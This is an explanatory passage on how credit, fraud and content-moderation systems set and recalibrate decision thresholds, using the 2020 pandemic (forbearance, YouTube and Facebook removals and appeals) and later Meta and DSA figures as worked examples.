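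Kowalik and colleagues found that forbearance protected the credit scores of people who used it. In 2019, missing a quarter of mortgage payments lowered a household's score by about 11 to 14 points. In 2020, it lowered the scores of households in forbearance by about 1 point. But fewer than 2% of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. The researchers calculate that without the protection, the average score would still have risen by 4.14 points between March and June, instead of 4.4.

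That calculation probably understates the effect of the relief law. It leaves out student loans, which had one of the two largest drops in delinquency that Goodman and colleagues found. It also covers only households that were up to date on their mortgage beforehand, so it counts the points they avoided losing but not any points gained by borrowers whose overdue loans were reported as current. Goodman and colleagues have no estimate comparable to the one for credit cards, which accounts for less than half of the rise. Credit cards may well have mattered most for the average household, while forbearance may well have mattered most for many of those at the bottom.

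Kowalik and colleagues found that, among households that started with similar scores, those in forbearance and not paying gained slightly less than those who kept paying, by 4.8 points in the lowest quarter of starting scores and 1.5 in the highest. Borrowers with low scores took forbearance more often and gained more points whether or not they took it, so the gap between 14 and 7 points in the New York Fed's comparison partly reflects who used the program.

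A lender's best response depends on why credit scores rose. If forbearance was the main cause, the lender could concentrate on checking applicants with paused loans, because a paused mortgage marked as current doesn't show whether the borrower can pay. Households that used government checks to pay down their credit cards really did have less debt, but their balances could grow back. If that was the main cause, scores could fall again across most of the lender's customers once the support ended.

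### The later rise in card delinquency

Credit card delinquency began to rise at the end of 2021. An essay from the St. Louis Fed, *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, examined whether people whose scores had recently improved were riskier than their scores implied. It followed working-age Americans whose scores had been below 600 three years earlier but above 600 one year earlier, so for the 2022 delinquency figures, the group had crossed 600 between 2019 and 2021.

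Before the pandemic, delinquency in this group followed much the same pattern as among all cardholders. Afterward, the gap between them widened and stayed wider. According to the essay, this suggests that people who improved their scores during the pandemic were less financially stable than people who had done so in other periods, including after the 2007–09 recession.

This would be expected if a score just above 600 had come to indicate more risk than it used to, because a lender with an unchanged cutoff would then have taken on riskier customers. But the comparison can't establish the cause, because higher living costs after 2021 could also have hurt people with weak finances more than others, even if their scores were accurate when they applied. The group of recent improvers had shrunk back to its usual size by the second quarter of 2023, so the problem was partly temporary.

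### Mortgage models in 2008 and 2020

A model can still rank loans usefully in a recession. Kündig and Sigrist (2025), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, compared five models on 538,942 US mortgages. For every year from 2008 to 2022, they trained the models on all earlier years and predicted which loans would become at least 90 days late, much like a lender that retrains its model every January.

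Over the whole period, the area under the ROC curve averaged between 0.77 and 0.78 for all five models. It stayed high during the financial crisis around 2008, although defaults rose sharply. In 2020 it fell considerably for every model, from the simplest to the most sophisticated, then rose again in the following years. Calibration followed a similar pattern.

In the financial crisis, the models still ranked borrowers correctly by risk, but the linear models predicted losses that were too high for 2009 and too low for 2010. Kündig and Sigrist think the lockdowns of 2020 caused defaults in a very different way. A waiter with an excellent credit record could suddenly lose his income while an office worker with a poor record kept hers, so changing the cutoff could not have corrected a ranking based on credit records.

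The meaning of "default" in the data may also have changed. Defaults in this dataset spiked in 2020 while delinquency on credit reports fell, probably because the mortgage records counted missed payments even when the borrower had permission to miss them. Someone who could afford to pay but paused as a precaution might be counted as having defaulted, and a credit model is poorly suited to predict that choice. The drop in accuracy in 2020 could therefore be partly due to borrowers who paused their mortgages but were still able to pay.

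*Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) gives a less favorable account of the financial crisis, citing a large loss of ranking accuracy on loans made in 2008 and 2009. But its source is a 2009 paper, and by then there had hardly been enough time to see how those loans performed.

The shock of 2020 also affected the forecasts for 2021. After learning from a year of unusually many defaults, all five models predicted very high losses for a bad case and overestimated the losses that followed. The error was especially large for the two models that let each region's risk change from year to year, while models with a fixed risk for each region reacted less. Rapid adaptation helps when a change lasts, but here it made the forecasts worse because the spike was temporary, which a lender couldn't have been sure of in January 2021.

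### Using the data from 2020 in later models

Lenders building a new model today have to decide how to handle data from the pandemic years. According to Breeden, most organizations have either left out 2020 and 2021 or included them without adjustment. Leaving them out can mean losing more than two years of data. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) trained a model on mortgages from 2015 and 2016 and tested it on mortgages from 2020 and 2021. It had to exclude all loans made from 2017 to 2019 because the period over which it tracked their outcomes spanned the change in reporting rules in the second quarter of 2020.

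Breeden, who works for the company Deep Future Analytics, proposes an adjustment that keeps the data. It divides the risk of default in any month into three parts:

log-odds of default = effect of the loan's age + effect of the calendar month + the borrower's own risk

Breeden estimated the effects of loan age and calendar month from mortgages going back to 1999, then held those effects fixed while a model learned the remaining differences between borrowers. A low default rate in a month of generous government support therefore doesn't make that month's borrowers look safe. The method estimates each month's effect directly, without relying on unemployment or other economic figures, which stopped predicting defaults in the usual way during the pandemic.

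The adjustment raised the Gini coefficient for 2020–2021 by an average of 0.28 and made little difference in other years. The Gini coefficient is twice the area under the ROC curve, minus 1, so this equals a gain of 0.14 in the area. Breeden attributes the gain to better training, because the adjustment separates the effects of the pandemic from the quality of borrowers. But models trained only on pre-pandemic years, such as 2016 and 2017, improved in the same way when tested on 2020–2021.

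The way the model was tested may also explain the gain. The data contain one row for each loan in each month, and the adjusted model received the actual effect of every calendar month, including those in the test period. If the Gini coefficient is calculated across all months together, a model can score well just by using differences in default rates between months. Suppose 1% of loans default in each of three bad months and 0.1% in each of the other 21. A score based only on the month would reach a Gini coefficient of about 0.46 without distinguishing between borrowers. A lender deciding on an application in early 2020 wouldn't have known which months would be bad. Comparing borrowers within each month would show how much of the gain comes from telling them apart better.

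The adjustment also assumes that a bad month multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, as in the correction for a changed base rate. That may be roughly right for a recession in which the usual risky borrowers default more often, but it is much less suitable for 2020 if, as Kündig and Sigrist believe, the lockdowns changed why people defaulted.

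## Content moderation in the 2020 pandemic

In 2020, online platforms lost most of the people who reviewed cases in the review band, which was a more basic problem than outdated models. Facebook, Google and Twitter sent their content reviewers home in mid-March. At first the companies didn't let them work from home, because of concerns about users' data. More than 30,000 people had been doing this work for the largest social networks, according to Scott and Kayali (2020) in *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content*.

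YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company chose between two ways of moderating videos with fewer reviewers. It could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. Instead, it let software remove more videos without review. The company knew that some of the extra removals would be mistakes, because in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged.

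### Why a shortage of reviewers moves the cutoffs

In the payments example, a shortage of reviewers changes the cutoffs even if the system's scores are perfectly accurate. With a review at $2, a wrongful block at $20 and a missed fraud at $200, the cutoffs were 0.90 and 0.01. When reviewers are scarce, each review also takes time that another case needed. If that raises the cost of a review to $10, the cutoffs move to 0.50 and 0.05, and both automatic bands grow. Above about $18, no case is worth reviewing, and the system blocks everything that scores above a single cutoff of 0.09.

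Most cases just above 0.09 are innocent, but with errors weighted this way, blocking them still does less expected harm than allowing them. A platform that worries much more about missed violations than about wrongful removals would therefore remove many more innocent videos after losing its reviewers, even if each score still corresponded to the same probability of a violation as in February.

### YouTube's removals and appeals

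The table combines YouTube's published figures for three quarters, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) and its earlier coverage. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

| | October–December 2019 | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
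| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube's post says that removals more than doubled, but they rose 87% by its totals. Appeals and their success rate each roughly doubled, as the post says, so the number of reinstated videos quadrupled.

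The first quarter was also an unusually low starting point. Its 6.1 million removals were about two million fewer than normal, according to WARC (2020). Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for the second quarter of 2019, so removals in the second quarter of 2020 were only 27% higher than a year earlier.

Software was the first to detect about 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter. Software also finds most of the videos that human reviewers judge, so this figure is not the share removed without human review.

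### Why neither percentage is an error rate

Uploaders did not appeal about 97% of the removals, so the appeal results don't show what share of the removals were wrong. That share could differ from the half of appeals that succeeded, and it could be higher than the 1.4% of removed videos that were reinstated.

Suppose that reviewers decided every appeal correctly and that all the appeals concerned removals from the same quarter. At least 161,000 removals were then wrong, and at least 164,000 were right. Nothing is known about the other 11 million, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 98.6%. To narrow that range, one has to assume how many wronged uploaders appeal:

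| Share of wronged uploaders who appeal | Wrongful removals, January–March | Wrongful removals, April–June |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41,000 (0.7%) | 161,000 (1.4%) |
| 50% | 82,000 (1.3%) | 322,000 (2.8%) |
| 10% | 410,000 (6.7%) | 1.6 million (14%) |
| 5% | 820,000 (13%) | 3.2 million (28%) |

The true share could be low. Three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to MyJoyOnline (2020), and few people will appeal the removal of a video that hardly anyone watched. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for most removals that no person had reviewed, so creators had less reason to appeal.

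The change between the quarters is more informative than either quarter's figures alone. The second quarter had about 160,000 more appeals than the first and 120,000 more reinstatements, so about 75% of the additional appeals succeeded. The additional reinstatements equaled 2.3% of the additional removals, compared with 0.7% of removals in the first quarter. If uploaders appealed wrongful removals as often as before, and the older kinds of removal were no less accurate, the additional removals were more than three times as likely to be mistakes as those in the first quarter. The Markup likewise took the rise in successful appeals as a sign that many removals had been errors.

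Some of these appeals are counted in a later quarter than the removals they contest. Google's *Transparency Report* says creators have 30 days to appeal, so a video removed in March could count as an appeal in April and a reinstatement in May. The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect label for whether the removal was correct. A senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision hears the appeal, but Techdirt reports that many creators find the results inconsistent, and describes a case from August 2020 that YouTube reversed after it drew wide attention.

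Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) warns against using appeals to measure accuracy at all. If a spam attack leads Facebook to remove more posts, appeals may rise even though its decisions are no worse. That argument applies to the number of appeals but doesn't explain why a larger share of them would succeed.

### A moved threshold or an outdated one

Much of the rise in YouTube's removals came from its decision to remove more violent extremism and child safety content at the expense of accuracy. The company says removals of suspected content in these areas more than tripled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 and those for child safety doubled. Child safety made up a third of all removals in the second quarter, so the two areas together account for roughly half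 of the increase.

The totals don't show the people this choice harmed. Scott and Kayali report that platforms closed scores of Syrian activists' accounts overnight, often with no right of appeal. Activists and journalists in Syria use social media to document possible war crimes, and their footage can look much like the propaganda the software is meant to catch.

New rules also contributed. A rule against false cures turns posts that used to be allowed into violations, so a model trained on earlier decisions will score them too low. The platform itself causes this concept shift. Facebook reported in its *Press Call Transcript* of August 2020 that it removed over 7 million pieces of harmful COVID-19 misinformation from Facebook and Instagram between April and June. YouTube's figures don't include a comparable count because it reported medical misinformation under "spam, misleading and scams"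 until the second quarter of 2022, according to its list of reporting changes (YouTube, 2025). That category came to about 3.2 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, which is only an upper limit for medical misinformation.

The mix of posts changed too. Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) that her agency saw a 600% increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic. The excerpt doesn't explain how this was measured, and the increase may partly reflect more people reporting what they saw. But if the only change was that violations became more common, a fixed cutoff should have become more precise, as in the payment example where fraud rose to 3%. A higher base rate can help explain why YouTube removed more videos, but not why a larger share of appeals succeeded.

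A shortage of appeal reviewers would have lowered the number of reinstatements, at least within the quarter, so it can't explain the increase either and may have hidden part of it. YouTube warned in March that appeals would take longer, though it later said it had assigned extra staff to them.

Most of the change at YouTube therefore seems to have come from the company moving its threshold on purpose. It warned in March that more videos would be removed, before the model had time to become outdated. Some of the mistakes may also have occurred because scores no longer meant what they used to, but the two causes can't be separated in the published figures. YouTube would have needed to compare error rates before and after March among videos that scored above the old cutoff.

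The risk of an outdated threshold grew when Facebook had fewer reviewers, because reviewers also produce the labels that keep a model current. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, said on the press call that people have to keep measuring and tuning the automation as users find new ways to express themselves or to avoid detection. With fewer reviewers, Facebook was less likely to notice such changes, which were probably more common during the pandemic.

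### Facebook and Instagram

*How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes Facebook's version of the two bands. Software may remove a post if a violation is nearly certain. It ranks less certain cases for reviewers by how harmful they could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules.

The results varied widely by category. Most of the table's figures for the first two quarters come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), and those for the third come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*. The figures count posts that the company removed or covered with a warning.

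| | January–March 2020 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Instagram, hate speech | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Facebook, child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
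| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Facebook's hate speech removals more than doubled, which Rosen attributed mainly to automation in more languages. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, therefore oversimplifies when it contrasts YouTube's over-removal with a decision by Facebook to remove less. Facebook's enforcement did fall in categories that depended on people. Reviewers couldn't look at graphic posts about suicide at home with their families around them. This left up more posts than the reviewers would have read themselves, because the software normally uses one reviewer's decision to find and remove many identical or similar posts.

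Not every drop was due to the pandemic. Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury content fell from 5 million to 1.7 million in the first quarter, when reviewers were away for only about two weeks, and then to 911,000 in the second.

Instagram had no appeals in the second quarter of 2020, according to the digital rights group EFF. In the first quarter, it had restored 16,200 posts after appeals against removals for child nudity or exploitation, or about 1.6% of those removed. In the second quarter, it restored 10. At the earlier rate, it would have restored nearly 8,000. Treating reinstatements as errors would therefore make Instagram's software look almost perfect in a period when it had lost its human supervisors.

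Facebook let people say that they disagreed with a decision, but usually didn't review the post again. It used the responses to look for patterns of error. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) explains that the company didn't count these responses as appeals until the second quarter of 2022, so two years of appeal figures aren't comparable with the rest.

Facebook nevertheless restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, all without an appeal. This was about 6% of such removals in the second quarter, compared with about 3% in the first. Access to appeals therefore cannot explain why Facebook restored so many more posts than Instagram, which restored 70, although EFF suggests that it does. According to Meta's *Restored content* (2022), the company can restore all copies of a wrongly removed post after finding a single mistake, which may explain the difference. The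 533,000 restored posts may therefore represent far fewer wrong judgments.

Facebook also lost its measure of the violating content it missed. It normally samples views to estimate *prevalence*, the share that go to violating content. This is much like a random audit of approved payments. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen said the company couldn't calculate prevalence in the second quarter for violent content or adult nudity. It had no figure for hate speech until the third quarter, when it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. So Facebook's reports don't show whether the extra 13 million hate speech removals reduced the amount of hate speech on the site.

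### The reviewers' return

Most of Facebook's reviewers were working from home by August 2020, and a small number had returned to offices to handle graphic content. Meta says it regained some manual review capacity in early September. It then found that some posts removed as violent content in the second quarter were about suicide or self-injury, and moved them to that category. Part of the apparent collapse in enforcement was therefore due to mislabeling, though Meta doesn't say how much.

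The recovery on Instagram in the third quarter suggests that enforcement had fallen because there were too few reviewers, not because there were fewer harmful posts. But two of the quarter's three months came before September, and Facebook also widened its rules on graphic suicide content during the quarter, so the return of reviewers can't explain the whole recovery.

King and Gotimer announced in August that Facebook would use software for the initial review of more content of every type, as it had long done for spam, rather than return to its old division of labor. Human reviewers would spend more of their time on appeals and on checking the software's accuracy.

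Faddoul, a researcher at Berkeley, called the change an experiment in its first weeks, in *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* (2020), as did Scott and Kayali. But the platforms changed their cutoffs, rules and appeals together, and their public reports include no comparison group. YouTube could have created one by having reviewers check a random sample of the videos that its software removed without human review. With a sample of 1,000, it could have estimated the share of wrongful removals to within about 3 percentage points.

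## How operators recalibrate and monitor thresholds

An operator who finds that automatic decisions have become less accurate can move the cutoff, refit the map from scores to probabilities, retrain the model or add new signals. Each repair usually takes more work than the one before it, but it can fix problems that the earlier ones can't. All of them work better with recent labels, which an automated system doesn't produce unless the operator arranges for it.

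### Choosing a repair

Operators can move the cutoff in minutes because it is a single number. This is the right fix when fraud becomes more or less common without looking different, or when the cost of a mistake or a review changes. Resetting the cutoff on too little data can make decisions worse, as it did in Bhatt and Sharma's replay of Bitcoin transactions.

Refitting the map corrects every score at once. *Platt scaling* uses recent cases with known outcomes to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*:

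new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

The log-odds of a score *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A value of *a* below 1 makes extreme scores less extreme, and *b* multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor. The base-rate correction for label shift is the special case in which *a* equals 1.

The overconfident model from the discussion of estimated precision gave scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 to payments that were fraudulent 90%, 75% and 60% of the time. Dividing the odds implied by each score by 6 gives 89%, 76% and 60%, all within one percentage point of the actual rates. With this correction, a payment needs an original score of about 0.98 to have an estimated 90% chance of being fraudulent.

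*Isotonic regression* sorts cases by score and merges neighbors whenever the higher-scoring ones turn out to be less risky. Suppose four groups of 100 payments, from lowest score to highest, contain 60, 78, 74 and 90 frauds. The method merges the middle two and gives both a probability of 76%. Because it doesn't assume a formula, it can follow any rising curve, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling. Also, no cutoff on the new probabilities can separate payments within a merged group.

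A bank with a single blocking cutoff can get the same result by moving the cutoff instead of refitting. Refitting helps when the best cutoff differs between payments. In Elkan's example, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment at a 4% risk of fraud, but a smaller payment only at a higher risk. With corrected probabilities, the bank doesn't have to adjust a separate cutoff for every amount.

Neither repair improves the ranking of cases, so neither can correct for a concept shift like the one in the parcel locker example. Retraining can, if the features still distinguish good cases from bad ones. A retrained model also gives the same payment a different score, so the operator has to set the cutoffs again. If fraudsters have learned to imitate good cases on every feature the model uses, retraining won't help unless the operator adds a new signal.

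| What has changed | Cheapest repair that can work |
|---|---|
| Fraud is more or less common but looks the same | Move the cutoff |
| Scores are too high or too low by varying amounts, but the ranking holds | Refit the map |
| The mix of familiar cases has changed | Often none, unless the review queue overflows |
| Unfamiliar cases arrive, or a feature means something new | Retrain |
| Frauds match good payments on every feature | Add signals |

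### Letting some blocked payments through

Blocking payments can make a new model look worse than the old one even if fraudsters haven't changed. In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described this problem at the payment company Stripe, where he was a manager. In his example, a fraud model went into use at the end of 2013. A year later, the team trained another on the same kind of data with the same features and algorithm, and it did much worse in validation. Manapat thought the drop was too large to be explained by fraudsters adapting, a common explanation. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the new data no longer represented the fraud that criminals were attempting.

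His remedy is to let through a random share of the payments the system would block, then wait to see which are fraudulent. Suppose a system scores a million payments from 0 to 100 and normally blocks the 100,000 that score above 50. It releases 5% of those, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. Precision is therefore about 80%, which means about 80,000 of the 100,000 payments are fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50, the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Each released payment counts 20 times in training the next model, because it represents 20 payments that scored above 50.

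At $200 per missed fraud, releasing 900 blocked payments in the running example would cost the bank about $160,000, whereas having analysts examine them would cost $1,800. Manapat imagines a risk team with $10,000 a month to spend on deliberate fraud losses. In the running example, that would pay for about 56 releases, enough to estimate precision only to within about 8 percentage points. A payment company also has to decide who bears the loss, because the merchant normally loses the money when a payment is disputed.

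A bank can learn more from the same budget by releasing more payments just above the cutoff, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. It then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. The bank can use the same records to test cutoffs it has never used, as long as payments at every score have some chance of release.

The estimates become unstable when the system releases very few payments, though. If it lets through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each payment it lets through counts as 10,000 in the estimate. Stripe's first estimates, which covered a rolling 90 days, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

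The payments also have to be independent, which they aren't when a fraudster retries a refused card. Manapat therefore recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session, which also prevents retries within the session from improving a fraudster's odds. If every attempt had its own 5% chance of release, a fraudster who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through.

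Stripe's account shows that a company has used this method on live payments, but it doesn't compare the money lost to fraud that Stripe deliberately allowed with the money the better models saved.

### How many decisions to audit

Auditing blocked payments costs much less than releasing them, but the resulting labels are analysts' judgments and may be wrong. A call to the cardholder can often settle whether a payment was fraudulent.

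Suppose the bank knows that precision used to be 89% and tests for a change at the 5% level. About 900 randomly chosen blocks give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 86%. That is a tenth of the day's blocks and less than 5% of what its analysts review in a day. A fall to 79% would take only about 90 audits. If the 89% comes from an earlier sample instead of long experience, detecting the 3-point fall takes about 1,900 audits in each period. (Certifying that a cutoff meets a target is a different task with its own label counts.)

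Approvals are much harder to audit because so few are fraudulent. If the fraud rate among them is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 contains one fraud on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If the rate doubled, the sample would contain two on average, but finding two would be little evidence of a change. Detecting the doubling with 80% power would take more than 10,000 audits, over half of the analysts' daily work.

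A small audit can still reveal a severe failure, such as the evasion in the running example, if analysts recognize the disguised frauds. If they don't, the bank has to wait for chargebacks to reveal it.

The bank could audit risky-looking approvals more often, as Manapat does with releases. But disguised frauds get some of the lowest scores, so it should also audit some approvals at random, regardless of score.

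A platform can audit its blocks more easily than a bank can, because its reviewers can recheck a removed post without putting it back online.

### Running a new model beside the old one

Before replacing a model, an operator can let the new one score live cases without acting on them. The operator then needs to check only the cases on which the two models disagree, because only those can show which is more accurate. If the new model would block payments that the old one approves, chargebacks will eventually show which model was right. If it would approve payments that the old one blocks, the operator has to audit or release some of those payments to find out. Manapat notes that one set of released payments can test any number of new models, whereas a live trial usually compares two.

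Running the old and new models side by side can't show how fraudsters will respond to the new one, because fraudsters experience only the old model's decisions. Hotmail's engineers learned this when spammers adapted within a week to techniques that had worked well on stored mail.

### Retraining schedules and claimed gains

Payment firms' retraining schedules vary widely, and most published results come from companies that sell fraud detection. FICO's *Closing the Gap on Fraud Model Degradation* treats annual retraining as normal and presents a product meant to make it less urgent. The company tested two versions of its Falcon model on payments from April 2008 to March 2009, one built on data from those months and the other on data from another period. When both flagged ten good accounts for every fraudulent one, the outdated version detected 9% fewer fraudulent accounts. Adding a layer that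 adjusts scores to recent fraud raised the outdated version's detection by 12.5%, to slightly above the newer version's.

FICO doesn't say how far apart the two periods were, so the 9% can't be read as a yearly rate of decay. The better model also had the advantage of being tested on the period it had learned from.

Stripe announced that it trains models every night and that an upgrade reduced fraud by over 25% in early tests (Finextra, *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*). In Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer reports that a simpler design, introduced in 2022, cut training time by over 85%, to less than two hours.

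Retraining a model quickly doesn't make its labels any newer. In Manapat's example, the team left the latest two months out of training and validation because disputes were still coming in. A model trained last night may reflect little of last week's fraud unless investigators have labeled some of it. In the replay by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators' labels reduced a sudden loss of precision, which is better evidence than the vendors offer. Frequent retraining also gives attackers more chances to poison the training data.

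Stripe's engineers look for new signals by studying past attacks in detail, such as patterns in the throwaway email addresses that fraudsters use. One new feature, which marked businesses under a distributed attack, hardly helped because the model had already learned the pattern from other data. Stripe has since let businesses add their own data, such as a customer's loyalty status, and claims that early users detect at least 15% more fraud with no more false positives. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* repeats Stripe's claim that a new model raised detection of card-testing attacks on its largest users from 59% to 97%. A system can detect more fraud by blocking more payments, so detection figures mean little without the matching false positive rate.

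A system with a low false positive rate can still have low precision. Stripe says its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both figures describe the same traffic, a million payments would include 1,000 frauds and 999 legitimate payments that are wrongly blocked. Even if the system caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

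### Model-risk guidance for banks

On April 17, 2026, American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice includes comparing a model's output with real outcomes and checking whether it still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If performance falls outside the limits the bank has set, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The same applies to models it buys from vendors, even if it can't see the code.

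Banks normally validate a model before its first use, but the guidance allows them to use it sooner if the need is urgent. In that case, the bank can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. This would suit a fraud team that has to replace a failing model within days.

The guidance contains no numerical limits, sample sizes or retraining schedule. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI, AI agents or simple fixed rules. If a fraud system combines a statistical model with a rule against payments over $1,000, the guidance covers the model but not the rule.

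The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a matching bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and says that regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out principles for validating and monitoring models. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

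Neither country's guidance is evidence that a particular repair works.

### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would reduce mistaken removals of posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It also added signals to some classifiers, turned off systems that an audit found were making too many mistakes, and began relying more on user reports for less serious violations.

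Much of this happened because priorities changed, not because the scores were outdated. Given the costs in the payment example, an operator that decides wrongful blocks are twice as bad as it used to think should raise the upper cutoff from 0.90 to 0.95, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the company didn't explain how it calculated the first figure. Social Media Today points out that a platform that removes much less will make fewer mistakes. For example, if 15% of removals are wrong, cutting removals from 10 million posts to 5 million reduces mistakes from 1.5 million to 750,000 without making any removal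 more likely to be right.

Precision avoids this problem. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. YouTube's 2020 figures lacked this kind of audit. Meta doesn't give its sample size, but about 3,000 labels would be enough to estimate a precision of 91% to within one percentage point.

The table shows Meta's worldwide precision figures and its figures for the share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content. They come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and from the first-quarter report.

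| | Precision, Facebook | Precision, Instagram | Views of violent content, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | not published | not published | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | not published | not published | about 0.09% |
| July–September 2025 | over 90% | over 87% | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | not published | not published | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% | 0.20–0.21% |

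Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Precision in 2026 was 90% or higher, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2024 estimate is rough and excluded actions against large spam attacks.

Higher thresholds should also leave more violations online. Views of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled over the period. Meta attributes the first increase partly to its effort to reduce mistakes, the one in the third quarter of 2025 largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, and the one in 2026 to real-world events. Prevalence in most other categories stayed about the same.

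If reviewers start to apply a rule more strictly, for example after training, the accuracy measured in an audit can change even though the system and the posts haven't. Operators can detect this by having reviewers relabel some old cases mixed in with new ones.

Instagram also seems to be removing much less in Europe. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a finding by Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If Meta now removes only the clearest violations, precision should rise.

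Operators also need to monitor for sudden faults. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, a spike that a quarterly average could easily hide.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The figures are hard to compare, even for one company. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated, with 97.6% of the automated decisions later confirmed as accurate.

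The apparent error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%, but the later report included comments for the first time, so the two figures may not be comparable. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, that would be about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. The figure's reliability depends on whether it comes from a random audit or only from users' appeals.

Figures from appeals are much higher. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the law took effect. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, neither figure is an error rate for all decisions.

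### Language models as moderators

Language models are now taking over some of this work. Meta first used them to clear posts from review queues when they were highly confident that a post broke no rules. This creates a band of automatic approvals, which needs its own audits. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta said in March 2026 it would rely less on outside moderators and more on such systems. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) also mentions a pilot.

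Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently outperforms the existing system. In early tests, a model for adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta doesn't say how many posts it tested or how it chose them. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits language models with reducing adult nudity's share of views on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

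A new model needs new cutoffs, because a score of 0.95 from a language model may not mean the same as 0.95 from the classifier it replaces. The company may also need to retest the language model whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

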